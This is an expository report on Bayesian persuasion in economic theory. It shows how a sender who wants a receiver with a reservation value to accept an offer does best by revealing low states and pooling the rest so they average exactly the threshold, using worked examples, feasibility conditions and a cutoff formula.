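# Optimal disclosure to a receiver with a reservation value: revealing low states and pooling the rest at the threshold

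## The sender, the receiver and the reservation value

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory that studies how one party, the sender, can influence the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what information she gets. The receiver is fully rational, knows how the sender produced the information, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Often she is deciding whether to accept an offer. She has an alternative worth a known amount, her reservation value, and accepts only if she expects the offer to be worth at least that much. The sender wants her to accept. In the basic case, his best policy is to tell her when the offer is very poor and to send the same message in all other cases, so that the average offer in those cases is worth exactly her reservation value.

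### A prosecutor and a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the idea with a courtroom example. A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and both the prosecutor and the judge put the probability of guilt at 0.3 before seeing any evidence. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she is willing to convict once the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask an expert witness) and must by law report the full result.

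If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge's belief that a defendant is guilty stays at 0.3 and she acquits everybody. If his investigation settles every case beyond doubt, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. He can get more convictions with an investigation that returns one of two results, g or i. A guilty defendant always gets g. An innocent one gets g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. The results for every 100 defendants are as follows.

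| | Result g | Result i | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Probability of guilt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

The bottom row comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The probability of guilt given g is the probability that a defendant is guilty and gets g, divided by the total probability of g: (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. This is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

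Small changes to the numbers show why the prosecutor cannot improve on this. If 31 innocent defendants got g instead of 30, the probability of guilt after g would drop to 30/61, about 0.49, and the judge would acquit everyone. If one guilty defendant got i instead of g, the prosecutor would lose that conviction and the conviction of one innocent defendant, because the judge convicts after g only if the group has at most one innocent defendant for each guilty one. That would leave 58 convictions.

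The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone without it, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she correctly decides all 40 cases in which she acquits and 30 of the 60 in which she convicts, which is also 70.

### The same problem with an offer

Later in the same article, Kamenica and Gentzkow replace the prosecutor with a firm and the judge with a consumer. The firm controls how much the consumer can learn before she decides whether to buy, for example by setting the length of a test drive or choosing which features work in a software trial. The rest of this report uses this version of the problem, which requires a few terms.

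The *state*, ω, is the unknown quantity that the receiver cares about, which here is a number, the value of the offer to her. The *prior*, F, is the probability distribution over states that both parties hold before any message, and its average is the prior mean. A *signal* is a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns a message to each state, possibly at random. (This literature uses "signal" for the whole rule, not for the message as in ordinary speech, so the prosecutor's investigation is a signal and g and i are its messages.) The receiver's *posterior* is her revised distribution over states after a message, and its average is the *posterior mean*.

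Her *reservation value*, r, is what her outside option is worth to her. She accepts when the posterior mean is at least r, which is why r is also called the threshold. Finally, the *payoff function*, v, gives the sender's expected payoff at each posterior mean x. For a sender who earns 1 if she accepts and 0 if she refuses,

v(x) = 0 when x < r, and v(x) = 1 when x ≥ r.

The courtroom fits this scheme if guilt is 1 and innocence is 0. The posterior mean is then the probability of guilt, and r is 0.5.

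Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the order of moves in six steps, which for an offer become:

1. The sender chooses a signal.
2. The receiver sees which signal he chose.
3. Chance draws the state from the prior.
4. Chance draws a message, with the probabilities that the signal lays down for that state.
5. The receiver sees the message.
6. She accepts or refuses.

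The sender's only choice is the disclosure rule, which he makes before the state exists, when he knows no more than the receiver does. He may see the state afterwards. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), for instance, the sender observes the state and then draws the message, which changes nothing as long as he follows the rule. In Kamenica's example, a school may know every student's ability even before it writes its grading policy. The model still applies if the student body is large, with F as the distribution of abilities, grades as messages, and probabilities as shares of students.

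### Three assumptions

The basic result requires the sender and the receiver to share a prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this assumption natural when the state is how well a product fits a particular consumer's taste. The assumption is harder to defend when the state is the product's general quality, because a firm has usually learned more about that than its customers have. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, analyze the case where the sender and the receiver have different priors.

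The sender must also be unable to depart from the signal he chose. This assumption matters much more, because a prosecutor who has just seen an i would want to report a g, and a judge who thought the prosecutor could do so would stop convicting on g. In court, the law provides the commitment. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, a prosecutor must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and he will want to disclose the rest. Kamenica and Gentzkow give other examples, including clinical trials, which must be registered before any patients are enrolled.

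Two objections to this assumption are weaker than they look. The first is that no prosecutor can discover the whole truth, whereas the model lets him choose a perfectly revealing investigation. But ω can stand for the most that any available investigation would uncover, which makes every investigation in the model feasible. The second is that a prosecutor with an unwelcome result might order another test. Under the best signal he has no reason to. After g the judge already convicts, so new evidence can only hurt him, and after i she is certain of innocence, so new evidence cannot change her mind. Even where commitment fails outright, the model is still of some use, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication between the same two parties gives the sender a larger gain.

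The remaining assumption is that a receiver who is exactly indifferent accepts. This matters because the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly indifferent every time she convicts. Suppose she acquitted at 0.5 instead. The prosecutor could give g to 29 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30, which would raise the probability of guilt after g to 30/59, about 0.51, and still get 59 convictions. By giving g to 29.5 or 29.9 innocent defendants on average, he could get closer to 60 convictions but never reach 60, so no investigation would be the best one. For this reason Kamenica points out that any equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side wants to deviate) that leaves her indifferent must have her decide in the sender's favour. The assumption simplifies the mathematics and makes almost no difference to the result, provided that the receiver acts on even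 a tiny advantage.

### When the average is all that matters

The definition of v above assumes that only the mean of the posterior matters, although in general a decision could depend on any feature of the distribution. The assumption holds for a receiver who gets ω from accepting and r from refusing and who is risk-neutral, so that she values a gamble at its average. If r is 0.7, she makes the same decision whether a message reveals that the offer is worth exactly 0.7 or leaves her with even odds of 0.4 and 1. The two messages are also worth the same to the sender if he cares only about her decision and not about the state itself.

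Economists now call such problems moment persuasion, where a moment is an average of some function of the state. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2023) defines the class broadly enough to include payoffs that depend on several moments at once. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026) has an example in which the sender's payoff is the product of two posterior means.

Both conditions are less restrictive than they sound. Suppose a risk-averse receiver gets utility u(ω) from accepting. She accepts when the average of u(ω) is at least the utility of her outside option. If we relabel the state as u(ω) and adjust the prior to match, she is risk-neutral in the new state. Dworczak and Kolotilin use the same kind of relabelling to turn the general problem into one about means. So when the receiver has only two actions, whether she counts as risk-neutral depends mostly on how we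 measure the state.

The sender's payoff can also depend on the state to some extent. If a dealer's commission rises linearly with ω, his expected payoff still depends only on the mean. The mean is no longer enough when the sender has a stake in something that the receiver does not care about, as in Rayo and Segal's (2010) *Optimal Information Disclosure*. Their sender has "prospects" that differ in profitability to him and relevance to the receiver, who accepts if the relevance she infers exceeds her opportunity cost. He typically does best by pooling profitable prospects of little relevance with relevant ones that earn him little, so that the relevant ones induce her to accept the others. His payoff from a pool depends on both its average profitability and its average relevance.

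### Why a jump leaves room for persuasion

Whether the sender can gain from controlling information depends on the shape of v. Because the receiver uses Bayes' rule, her posterior mean equals her prior mean on average, whatever the signal. So if v is a straight line, every signal gives the sender the same expected payoff. If v is convex (bends upwards), spreading out her beliefs helps him, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he should reveal everything. If v is concave (bends downwards), he should reveal nothing.

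The sender's payoff is 0 when the receiver's posterior mean is below r and 1 when it is at least r. Suppose the prior mean is below r, so that she refuses if she hears nothing. The sender then earns 0 without disclosure, so bad news cannot hurt him, while good news that raises her mean to r earns him 1. He can therefore offset optimism in some states with pessimism in others without lowering his payoff. Raising her mean above r gains him nothing more. The prosecutor's investigation accordingly makes the judge certain of innocence in 40 cases and raises her probability of guilt only to 0.5 in the other 60.

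If the prior mean is at or above r, a sender with this payoff gains nothing from disclosure and should stay silent. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a more general result for receivers with finitely many actions. A sender whose payoff does not depend on the state gains from persuasion whenever the receiver's default action is not the sender's favourite and a slight change in belief would not alter that action.

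### Where the model came from

The mathematics predates its application to disclosure and came out of work on nuclear arms control. Kamenica recounts that from 1966 to 1968 the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of economists, including Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. One worry was that the American negotiating strategy over a series of conferences might reveal the nature of the American arsenal. Aumann and Maschler studied two players who repeatedly play the same zero-sum game, where only one of them knows which of two possible games it is. Every move by the informed player may reveal what he knows, and choosing how much to reveal is mathematically the same as the sender's problem. They solved it by "concavification", which means plotting the payoff against the uninformed player's belief, drawing the lowest concave curve that never dips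 below the plot, and reading off its height at the prior.

For decades that work stayed within the theory of repeated games, and economists began to model an explicit choice of information separately. In 2007, Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo let a sender decide how many times to run a fixed yes-or-no test. Rayo and Segal let the sender choose any signal and gave the receiver an opportunity cost, which is equivalent to a reservation value. Kamenica and Gentzkow then stated the problem for arbitrary preferences and arbitrary signals. *Persuasion and Matching* (2025) treats their article and Rayo and Segal's as the two founding works of the field.

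Concavification can be drawn only when there are two or three states. When a consumer's value for a product can be any number in a range, her belief about it is a whole distribution, which can't be plotted on one axis of a graph. In their consumer example, Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that under the firm's best signal, consumers who buy are just indifferent and those who do not buy are sure that they should not, but conceded that they could not easily solve for the signal. Several economists, including Anton Kolotilin in 2018, found ways around this problem for payoffs that depend only on the mean of the receiver's belief. Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, did so by treating the sender as a consumer who buys posterior beliefs at market prices, with the prior as her endowment. The prices can be used to test whether a proposed signal is optimal.

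### A running example

In one example, the state is the value of an offer to the receiver and is uniform on [0,1], so its prior mean is 0.5. Her reservation value is 0.7. The sender earns 1 if the receiver accepts and 0 if she refuses.

If the receiver learns nothing, she expects a value of 0.5 and refuses. If she learns the exact value, she accepts whenever it is 0.7 or more, which happens 30 per cent of the time. The sender can do better than in either case with a crude rule, telling her only whether the value is above or below 0.5. When she hears "above", the possible values run from 0.5 to 1 and average 0.75, so she accepts. This happens half the time.

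That rule still gives the receiver an average of 0.75 when she needs only 0.7 to accept, so the sender could include some worse offers among the good ones. The prosecutor did not have to choose which innocent defendants to include, because they were all the same to him. Here, offers worth 0.45 and 0.05 are both below her threshold, but the second lowers the average much more.

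## Which beliefs a signal can produce: the Bayes-plausibility constraint

The sender's payoff depends only on the beliefs that his signal leaves the receiver with. He can therefore start by looking for the best distribution of beliefs among those that some signal can produce. For complete beliefs, the only requirement is that they average to the prior. Posterior means have to meet a further requirement, which prevents the sender in the running example from getting his offer accepted 71.4 per cent of the time, the figure that a simple calculation gives.

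### Posteriors average to the prior

Suppose for now that there are finitely many states. Let μ₀(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, and π(s|ω) the probability that the signal sends message s in that state. Let μ_s(ω) be the posterior probability of ω after s, and τ(μ_s) the overall probability that the receiver ends up with the belief μ_s. (Two messages that leave her with the same belief count as one.) Bayes' rule is then

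μ_s(ω) = π(s|ω) μ₀(ω) / τ(μ_s).

Multiply both sides by τ(μ_s) and add up over all messages. The probabilities π(s|ω) sum to 1, because the sender always sends some message, so what remains is

Σ_s τ(μ_s) μ_s(ω) = μ₀(ω) for every state ω.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property Bayes plausible. The distribution of the judge's two beliefs in the courtroom example is Bayes plausible, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

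The average in this constraint uses the receiver's own probabilities. A sender who disagrees with her about the prior may expect her beliefs to move, on average, in the direction he wants. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. A pilot test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5 will move his expectation to either 1.5 or 1.83. Under his probabilities, the two outcomes average to 1.7, as the constraint requires. The politician gives the lower expectation a probability of only 0.10, so she expects an average of 1.8. But Alonso and Câmara prove that disagreement does not enlarge the set of belief distributions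 that a sender can produce.

### From beliefs back to a signal

Any Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors comes from some signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this by solving Bayes' rule for the signal:

π(s|ω) = μ_s(ω) τ(μ_s) / μ₀(ω).

Suppose the prosecutor wanted the judge to believe 0.1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, which averages to 0.3. According to the formula, a guilty defendant should get the incriminating result with probability 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 5/6, and an innocent one with probability 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 5/14. Out of 100 defendants, 25 guilty and 25 innocent people get this result, so the judge's belief after seeing it is 0.5. She convicts these 50 defendants, ten fewer than under the best investigation.

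Now suppose he wanted beliefs of 0.5 and 0.7, each half the time. These average to 0.6 rather than the prior of 0.3, so the formula gives impossible probabilities. A guilty defendant would have to get one result with probability 0.83 and the other with probability 1.17. In general, the formula's probabilities for each state sum to 1 exactly when the beliefs average to the prior.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show in their online appendix that the sender never needs more messages than there are states, or more than the receiver has actions. Suppose the receiver can only accept or refuse. If her posterior mean is at least r after each of several messages, it is still at least r when the sender merges them into one. Two messages are therefore enough, even when the state can be any number in an interval. The appendix also extends the averaging result to such infinite sets of states.

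### Reading the value of persuasion off a graph

With two states, a belief is a single number, so the sender's payoff can be plotted against it. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the probability of guilt is below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. If a signal produces two beliefs, one on each side of the prior, Bayes plausibility fixes how often each must occur. The prosecutor's expected payoff is then the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph.

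A fully revealing investigation joins (0, 0) to (1, 1), and this line has a height of 0.3 at the prior of 0.3. An investigation that produces beliefs of 0.1 and 0.5 gives a height of 0.5. The best investigation joins (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and gives a height of 0.6.

If we do this at every prior, the greatest heights form the *concave closure*, V, of the payoff function, which is the curve Aumann and Maschler drew in their concavification. For the prosecutor, V(μ) = 2μ up to μ = 0.5 and V(μ) = 1 after that. The value of persuasion is the vertical gap between V and the original graph at the prior. The prosecutor could get 20 per cent of defendants convicted with a prior of 0.1, and 90 per cent with a prior of 0.45.

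### Why averages are not enough for posterior means

In the running example, the receiver's full belief is too complex to plot, but her posterior mean fits on one axis. Drawing the same picture with the mean in place of the belief gives an upper bound on the sender's expected payoff, which a signal may not be able to reach. The concave closure of the payoff rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.7, 1), so at the prior mean of 0.5 the bound is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714.

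To earn that much, the sender would need a posterior mean of 0.7 with probability 5/7 and a posterior mean of 0 with probability 2/7. These average to the prior mean of 0.5, but no signal produces them. No offer is worth less than 0, so a receiver whose expectation is 0 must be certain that the offer is worth exactly 0. Under the uniform prior such an offer has probability zero, so the sender cannot produce that belief with probability 2/7. *Optimal Information Disclosure: A Linear Programming Approach* (Kolotilin, 2018) makes the same point for any prior with a density. Therefore, 0.714 is only an upper bound.

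The sender can reach the bound under a different prior with the same mean. Suppose half of all offers are worth 0 and half are worth 1. The sender recommends every offer worth 1 and 3/7 of the worthless ones. The recommended offers make up 0.5 + 0.214 = 0.714 of the total and have an average value of 0.5/0.714 = 0.7, so the receiver accepts them all. Under the uniform prior, the sender falls short of the bound because too few offers are sufficiently bad.

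Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the difficulty with three states, −1, 0 and 1. The receiver chooses the action that equals her posterior mean, and the sender's payoff is the square of that action. (The article restricts actions to the range from 0 to 1, but the example needs actions down to −1.) The concave closure equals 1 everywhere, because a mixture of the means −1 and 1 can average to anything in between. But the receiver's mean is −1 or 1 only when she is certain of that state, so no signal can produce only these two means if state 0 is possible. If the three states are equally likely, the sender does best to reveal everything. He then earns 1 in states −1 and 1 but 0 in state 0, so his expected payoff is 2/3 rather than 1.

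Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can gain from disclosure exactly when the concave closure over means is higher at the prior mean than his payoff there.

A signal can produce any distribution of complete beliefs that averages to the prior, because a belief records a separate probability for each state. A mean combines those probabilities into one number, so a receiver with a mean of 0 may be sure of state 0 or may think −1 and 1 equally likely. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) gives affine independence of the states as a condition under which matching the prior's average is enough for means as well. This condition rules out three or more states on a single line, so with numerical states, matching the average is sure to be enough only when there are two.

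### Mean-preserving contractions

The missing requirement is that the distribution of posterior means must be a *mean-preserving contraction* of the prior. A signal assigns some fraction of each state's probability to each message, and the posterior mean after a message is the average of the states assigned to it, weighted by the probability each contributes. Pooling states in this way leaves the overall mean unchanged and moves extreme values towards the middle.

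Let F(x) be the probability that the state is at most x, and G(x) the probability that the posterior mean is at most x. Then G is a mean-preserving contraction of F when

∫₀ˣ G(t) dt ≤ ∫₀ˣ F(t) dt for every x between 0 and 1, with equality at x = 1.

Some signal produces G if and only if G meets this condition.

The integral of F up to x is the average amount by which the state falls short of x, counting states above x as a shortfall of zero. Suppose offers of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, and take x = 0.5. A receiver who learns the exact value faces a shortfall of 0.3 half the time, or 0.15 on average. If the sender pools the two offers, the receiver's posterior mean is always 0.5, so the shortfall is zero. Pooling lets good offers offset bad ones, so it can reduce the average shortfall but never increase it. At x = 1 the average shortfall is 1 minus the mean, so equality there means that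 the two distributions have the same mean.

The proposal to produce means of 0 and 0.7 fails this condition. At x = 0.2, its average shortfall is 2/7 × 0.2 = 0.057, nearly three times the maximum set by the uniform prior, 0.2²/2 = 0.02. The proposal fails at every x between 0 and 4/7 and passes for x ≥ 4/7.

### What Blackwell and Strassen proved

The pooling argument shows that every signal produces a distribution that meets the integral condition. The converse is that every distribution meeting the condition comes from some signal. It is harder to prove, and economists usually credit it to David Blackwell or Volker Strassen.

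In the early 1950s, Blackwell studied how to compare experiments. One experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to its results, or garbling them, can reproduce the other. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (2022) restates his theorem in terms of beliefs: someone who receives a signal can garble it to produce a new distribution of beliefs exactly when the new distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the old one. The same holds at each step along a chain of intermediaries. If the sender fully reveals the state, the posterior mean equals the state and has distribution F. Kolotilin explains the result by treating every other signal the sender can use as a garbling of full disclosure.

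Strassen's theorem (1965) states that if G is a mean-preserving contraction of F, there are random variables X and Y, with distributions G and F, such that the expected value of Y given X is X. Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's theorem*, argues that this does not by itself give the sender a signal with X as the message and Y as the state, because Strassen constructs both variables. In an economic model, the state is already there and the sender can choose only the message. Strassen's theorem alone shows what a sender could achieve if he could also choose the state, subject to its distribution.

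Sinander closes the gap with a separate theorem, which requires a source of randomness independent of the state. The extra step is small. The joint distribution of X and Y determines how likely each posterior mean should be in each state, and the sender draws his message with those probabilities once the state occurs. Sinander acknowledges that the set of feasible distributions is the same either way, so the dispute is over which theorem to credit. Versions of the right theorem go back to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1929.

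The condition depends on what the receiver knows beforehand. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, studies a receiver who already has some information. Her final posterior means must be at least as spread out as her initial ones, which adds a lower bound to the integral condition. For a prior with a density, Sorokin proves that the two bounds together are enough only if she initially knows which interval of some partition contains the state and nothing more. For example, two receivers may both expect an offer to be worth 0.5, but one knows only that its value is between 0 and 1, while the other has learned that it is between 0.4 and 0.6. No message can raise the second receiver's mean to 0.7, but the distribution of initial means does not distinguish her from the first. Applying the integral condition separately to each initial observation, with the receiver's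 belief at that point as the prior, solves this problem.

The integral condition also works only when the state is a single number. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* points out that it has no direct analogue when an offer has several attributes that matter separately. A more general requirement still applies, which is that no convex function may have a higher average under the posterior means than under the prior. In one dimension, this is equivalent to the integral condition.

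### Signals as curves

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) represent the condition graphically in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*. Each signal has a curve whose height at x is the integral of G up to x. The slope of this curve at x is G(x), which never decreases, so the curve is convex.

For the uniform prior, a signal that reveals nothing gives a curve that stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 1 to 0.5. A signal that reveals everything gives the parabola x²/2, which has the same endpoints. Every other signal's curve lies between these two, and every convex curve between them comes from some signal.

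The crude rule from the running example, which tells the receiver only whether the value is above or below 0.5, produces posterior means of 0.25 and 0.75. Its curve is flat up to 0.25, has slope 0.5 up to 0.75 and slope 1 after that, and it touches the parabola at x = 0.5. A curve touches the full-information curve at a point only if no message mixes states from below that point with states from above it.

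The curve also shows the probability of acceptance, which is 1 minus its slope just to the left of 0.7. For the crude rule, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The sender wants that slope to be as small as possible. The impossible pair of means, 0 and 0.7, corresponds to a straight line from the origin with slope 2/7. This line starts out above the parabola because the parabola is flat at the origin. The smallest permissible slope is that of a tangent to the parabola.

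Kamenica adds that one signal is more informative than another exactly when its curve is at least as high everywhere, but this holds only for information about the mean. A signal could reveal how far an offer is from 0.5 without revealing on which side (Kolotilin uses such a signal for another purpose). The receiver would learn a good deal about the state, but her posterior mean would stay at 0.5 and the curve would be the same as for no information. Many signals can share a curve, and a sender whose payoff depends only on the mean is indifferent among them.

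*The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) also uses this picture for senders who face outside limits on how informative their signals may be. For example, a regulator's minimum disclosure requirement raises the lower curve.

### Testing a proposed distribution

*Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) gives a quick test of whether a signal can produce two given posterior means when the prior is continuous. If the states below some cutoff average to the lower mean, the states above it must average at least the higher mean. For means of 0.2 and 0.7 under the uniform prior, the cutoff is 0.4 and the states above it average exactly 0.7, so the pair is feasible. For 0 and 0.7, the cutoff is 0 and the states above it average only 0.5, so the pair is not feasible. When the prior is uniform on an interval, two means on either side of the midpoint are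 feasible if they are no further apart than half the interval's length.

With any finite number of posterior means, the integral condition reduces to a comparison of averages:

1. Check that the proposed means, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior mean.
2. Take the lowest proposed mean and note its probability, q. Compare it with the average of the worst states that together have probability q. The proposed mean must not be lower.
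3. Do the same for the lowest two means taken together, then the lowest three, and so on.

The proposal is feasible if and only if it passes every comparison. Passing is necessary because messages that the sender uses, say, 40 per cent of the time cannot be worse news, on average, than the worst 40 per cent of states. It is sufficient because the proposal's curve is a straight line between neighbouring means, and each comparison checks that line where it is most likely to cross the full-information curve.

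| Prior | Proposed means (probability) | Average of lowest messages | Average of worst states with the same probability | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0.25 (50%), 0.75 (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0 (28.6%), 0.7 (71.4%) | 0 | 0.143 | No |
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0.1 (20%), 0.2 (16%), 0.7 (64%) | 0.1, then 0.144 | 0.1, then 0.18 | No |
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0.2 (40%), 0.7 (60%) | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
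| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 (28.6%), 0.7 (71.4%) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| −1, 0 or 1, equally likely | −1 (50%), 1 (50%) | −1 | −0.667 | No |

The third proposal shows why one comparison is not always enough. Its lowest mean passes, but its lowest two together average 0.144, which is below the 0.18 average of the worst 36 per cent of offers, so the proposal fails. The fourth proposal gets the offer accepted 60 per cent of the time and passes with an exact tie, so the lower message must go to all the offers worth less than 0.4 and to no others.

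## Finding the best rule when only acceptance counts

A signal with posterior means 0.2 and 0.7 gets the offer accepted 60 per cent of the time, and no signal does better. The sender can pool offers worth more than the receiver's reservation value with offers worth less, and she will accept them all as long as their average value is at least her reservation value. To include as many of the less valuable offers as possible, he starts with those closest to the reservation value.

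### The surplus as a budget

Let a(ω) be the probability that the receiver accepts in state ω. Every message that persuades her must leave her with a posterior mean of at least r, so the states in which she accepts must average at least r when taken together:

∫ a(ω)(ω − r) dF(ω) ≥ 0.

The sender needs only two messages to produce any a that meets this condition. He sends "accept" with probability a(ω) and "refuse" otherwise. The receiver follows both recommendations because the mean state is at least r after "accept" and, since the prior mean is below r, less than r after "refuse". The sender's problem is therefore to maximize the total probability of acceptance subject to one inequality.

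Each state above r helps him by counting as an acceptance and adding ω − r to the left-hand side. In the running example, offers worth at least 0.7 make up 30 per cent of the total and exceed 0.7 by 0.15 on average, so they create a surplus of 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045.

A state ω below r uses up r − ω of this surplus. An offer worth 0.65 uses 0.05 and an offer worth 0.05 uses 0.65, yet the sender earns 1 from either. He should therefore include the offers just below 0.7 first and work downwards. Including every offer between c and 0.7 uses (0.7 − c)²/2, which equals the full surplus of 0.045 at c = 0.4. The receiver then accepts every offer worth 0.4 or more, which is 60 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent under full disclosure and none if the sender reveals nothing.

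Any other choice of low offers wastes some of the surplus. Suppose the sender left out some offers worth 0.5 and included equally many worth 0.3. If he swapped them, the receiver would accept just as often, and he would use 0.2 less surplus on each offer, which he could use to get more offers accepted. Telling her only whether the value is above 0.5 includes the right low offers but too few of them, using 0.02 of the surplus and leaving 0.025 unused.

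In *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014) apply the same argument to an adviser who earns a fee whenever an investor takes a risk. With a finite number of states, the surplus usually runs out partway through one of them. In one of their illustrations, the investor gains 2 in the good state and loses 1 or 4 in the two bad ones. If these states have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the good state creates a surplus of 0.6. The milder bad state uses 0.4 of it, and the remaining 0.2 covers a probability of 0.2/4 = 0.05 in the worse one, so the investor invests 75 per cent of the time. If the adviser used the surplus on the worse state first, it would cover only half of that state, and the investor would invest 45 per cent of the time.

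This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity and may pack part of an item. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single cutoff still describes the solution when there are finitely many states. The states can be laid end to end on a line of length 1, from worst to best, each with a length equal to its probability. In the example, the worst state runs from 0 to 0.3, the milder one from 0.3 to 0.7 and the good one from 0.7 to 1. The investor should hear "invest" whenever a point drawn at random from the line falls above 0.25.

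Renault and colleagues prove that there is only one best way to use the surplus if no two bad states are equally bad. The prosecutor example doesn't meet this condition, because all the innocent defendants are equally bad.

### The cutoff formula

The same reasoning works for any prior with a density, as long as the prior mean is below r and some states are above it. The sender lowers the cutoff ω* until the included states have used up the whole surplus:

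∫ (ω − r) dF(ω) = 0, where the integral runs over the states from ω* upwards.

Dividing by the probability of those states gives

E[ω | ω ≥ ω*] = r.

The states above the cutoff ω* must average exactly the reservation value. If the density is positive everywhere, only one cutoff satisfies this, because the average of the states above the cutoff rises steadily from the prior mean to the highest state as the cutoff goes up. The receiver accepts with probability 1 − F(ω*).

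Under a uniform prior on [0,1], the states above ω* average (1 + ω*)/2, which equals r when ω* = 2r − 1. The table compares this prior with two others at r = 0.7. Low values are more common than high ones under the first prior listed and less common under the last. The final column shows the simple upper bound, the prior mean divided by r.

| Density of the prior | Prior mean | Cutoff | Acceptance, best rule | Acceptance, full disclosure | Upper bound |
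|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − ω) | 0.333 | 0.55 | 0.203 | 0.09 | 0.476 |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.714 |
| 2ω | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.938 | 0.51 | 0.952 |

The sender would reach the upper bound only if the refused offers were worth 0. Under the last prior he comes close, because very few offers are refused and they are all poor. Under the first prior about 80 per cent of offers are refused, and their average value is 0.24.

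### The tangent line

Gentzkow and Kamenica represent signals as curves, which gives another way to find the same answer. The probability of acceptance is 1 minus the slope of the signal's curve just to the left of r, so Kamenica looks for the curve with the smallest slope there.

Take any signal's curve, and let h be its height at 0.7 and s its slope just to the left. Draw the straight line with slope s through the point (0.7, h). Because the curve is convex, it never drops below this line. The curve also never rises above the parabola x²/2, so the line can't either. The highest line with slope s that stays under the parabola is the tangent that touches it at x = s, and at x = 0.7 this tangent has a height of 0.7s − s²/2. So h can be at most that. It must also be at least 0.2, the height of the no-information curve at 0.7. Putting the two together,

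0.2 ≤ 0.7s − s²/2, or equivalently (s − 0.4)(s − 1) ≤ 0.

The slope must therefore lie between 0.4 and 1, so no signal gets the offer accepted more than 60 per cent of the time. This completes the proof for the running example. Dworczak and Martini's prices give a second proof, and they also work for many other payoff functions.

The line with slope 0.4 touches the parabola at 0.4 and meets the no-information curve at 0.7. Touching the parabola at 0.4 means that, under the best rule, the sender never mixes offers worth less than 0.4 with offers worth more. Because the rule's curve meets the no-information curve at 0.7, it must have slope 1 from there on, so the receiver's posterior mean is never above 0.7. The other solution, s = 1, is the slope of the no-information curve itself and corresponds to saying nothing and never getting an acceptance.

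Kamenica acknowledges that one can solve such a simple case directly and uses it only to illustrate the method. The curves are more useful when the receiver has several actions to choose from.

### What the receiver learns

Under the best rule, half of the offers that the receiver accepts are worth less than 0.7. She would refuse them if she knew their value, but she can't tell them apart from the offers between 0.7 and 1. Her posterior mean after "accept" is exactly 0.7, so its distribution has an atom there (a single value with positive probability, which here is 0.6). The distribution has no mass between 0.4 and 0.7 or above 0.7, because the sender pools every state above 0.4.

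The atom is at the lowest average the receiver will accept. If the sender lowered the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.39, the pool would average 0.695 and the receiver would refuse everything. If he raised it to 0.41, the pool would average 0.705 and he would lose only one percentage point of acceptance. Babichenko and colleagues state more generally that the receiver still accepts after the high message if the cutoff is above the best one.

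The receiver refuses offers worth less than 0.4 whether the sender reveals each one or pools them together, so he is indifferent between the two. If he reveals them, the rule is an example of *upper censorship*, which reveals every state below a cutoff and pools every state above it. The receiver's posterior mean is then spread evenly over [0, 0.4], with the atom at 0.7. If he pools them, her posterior mean after "refuse" is 0.2. He could also sort them into bands or reveal only some of them, and all of these signals lead to the same decision in every state.

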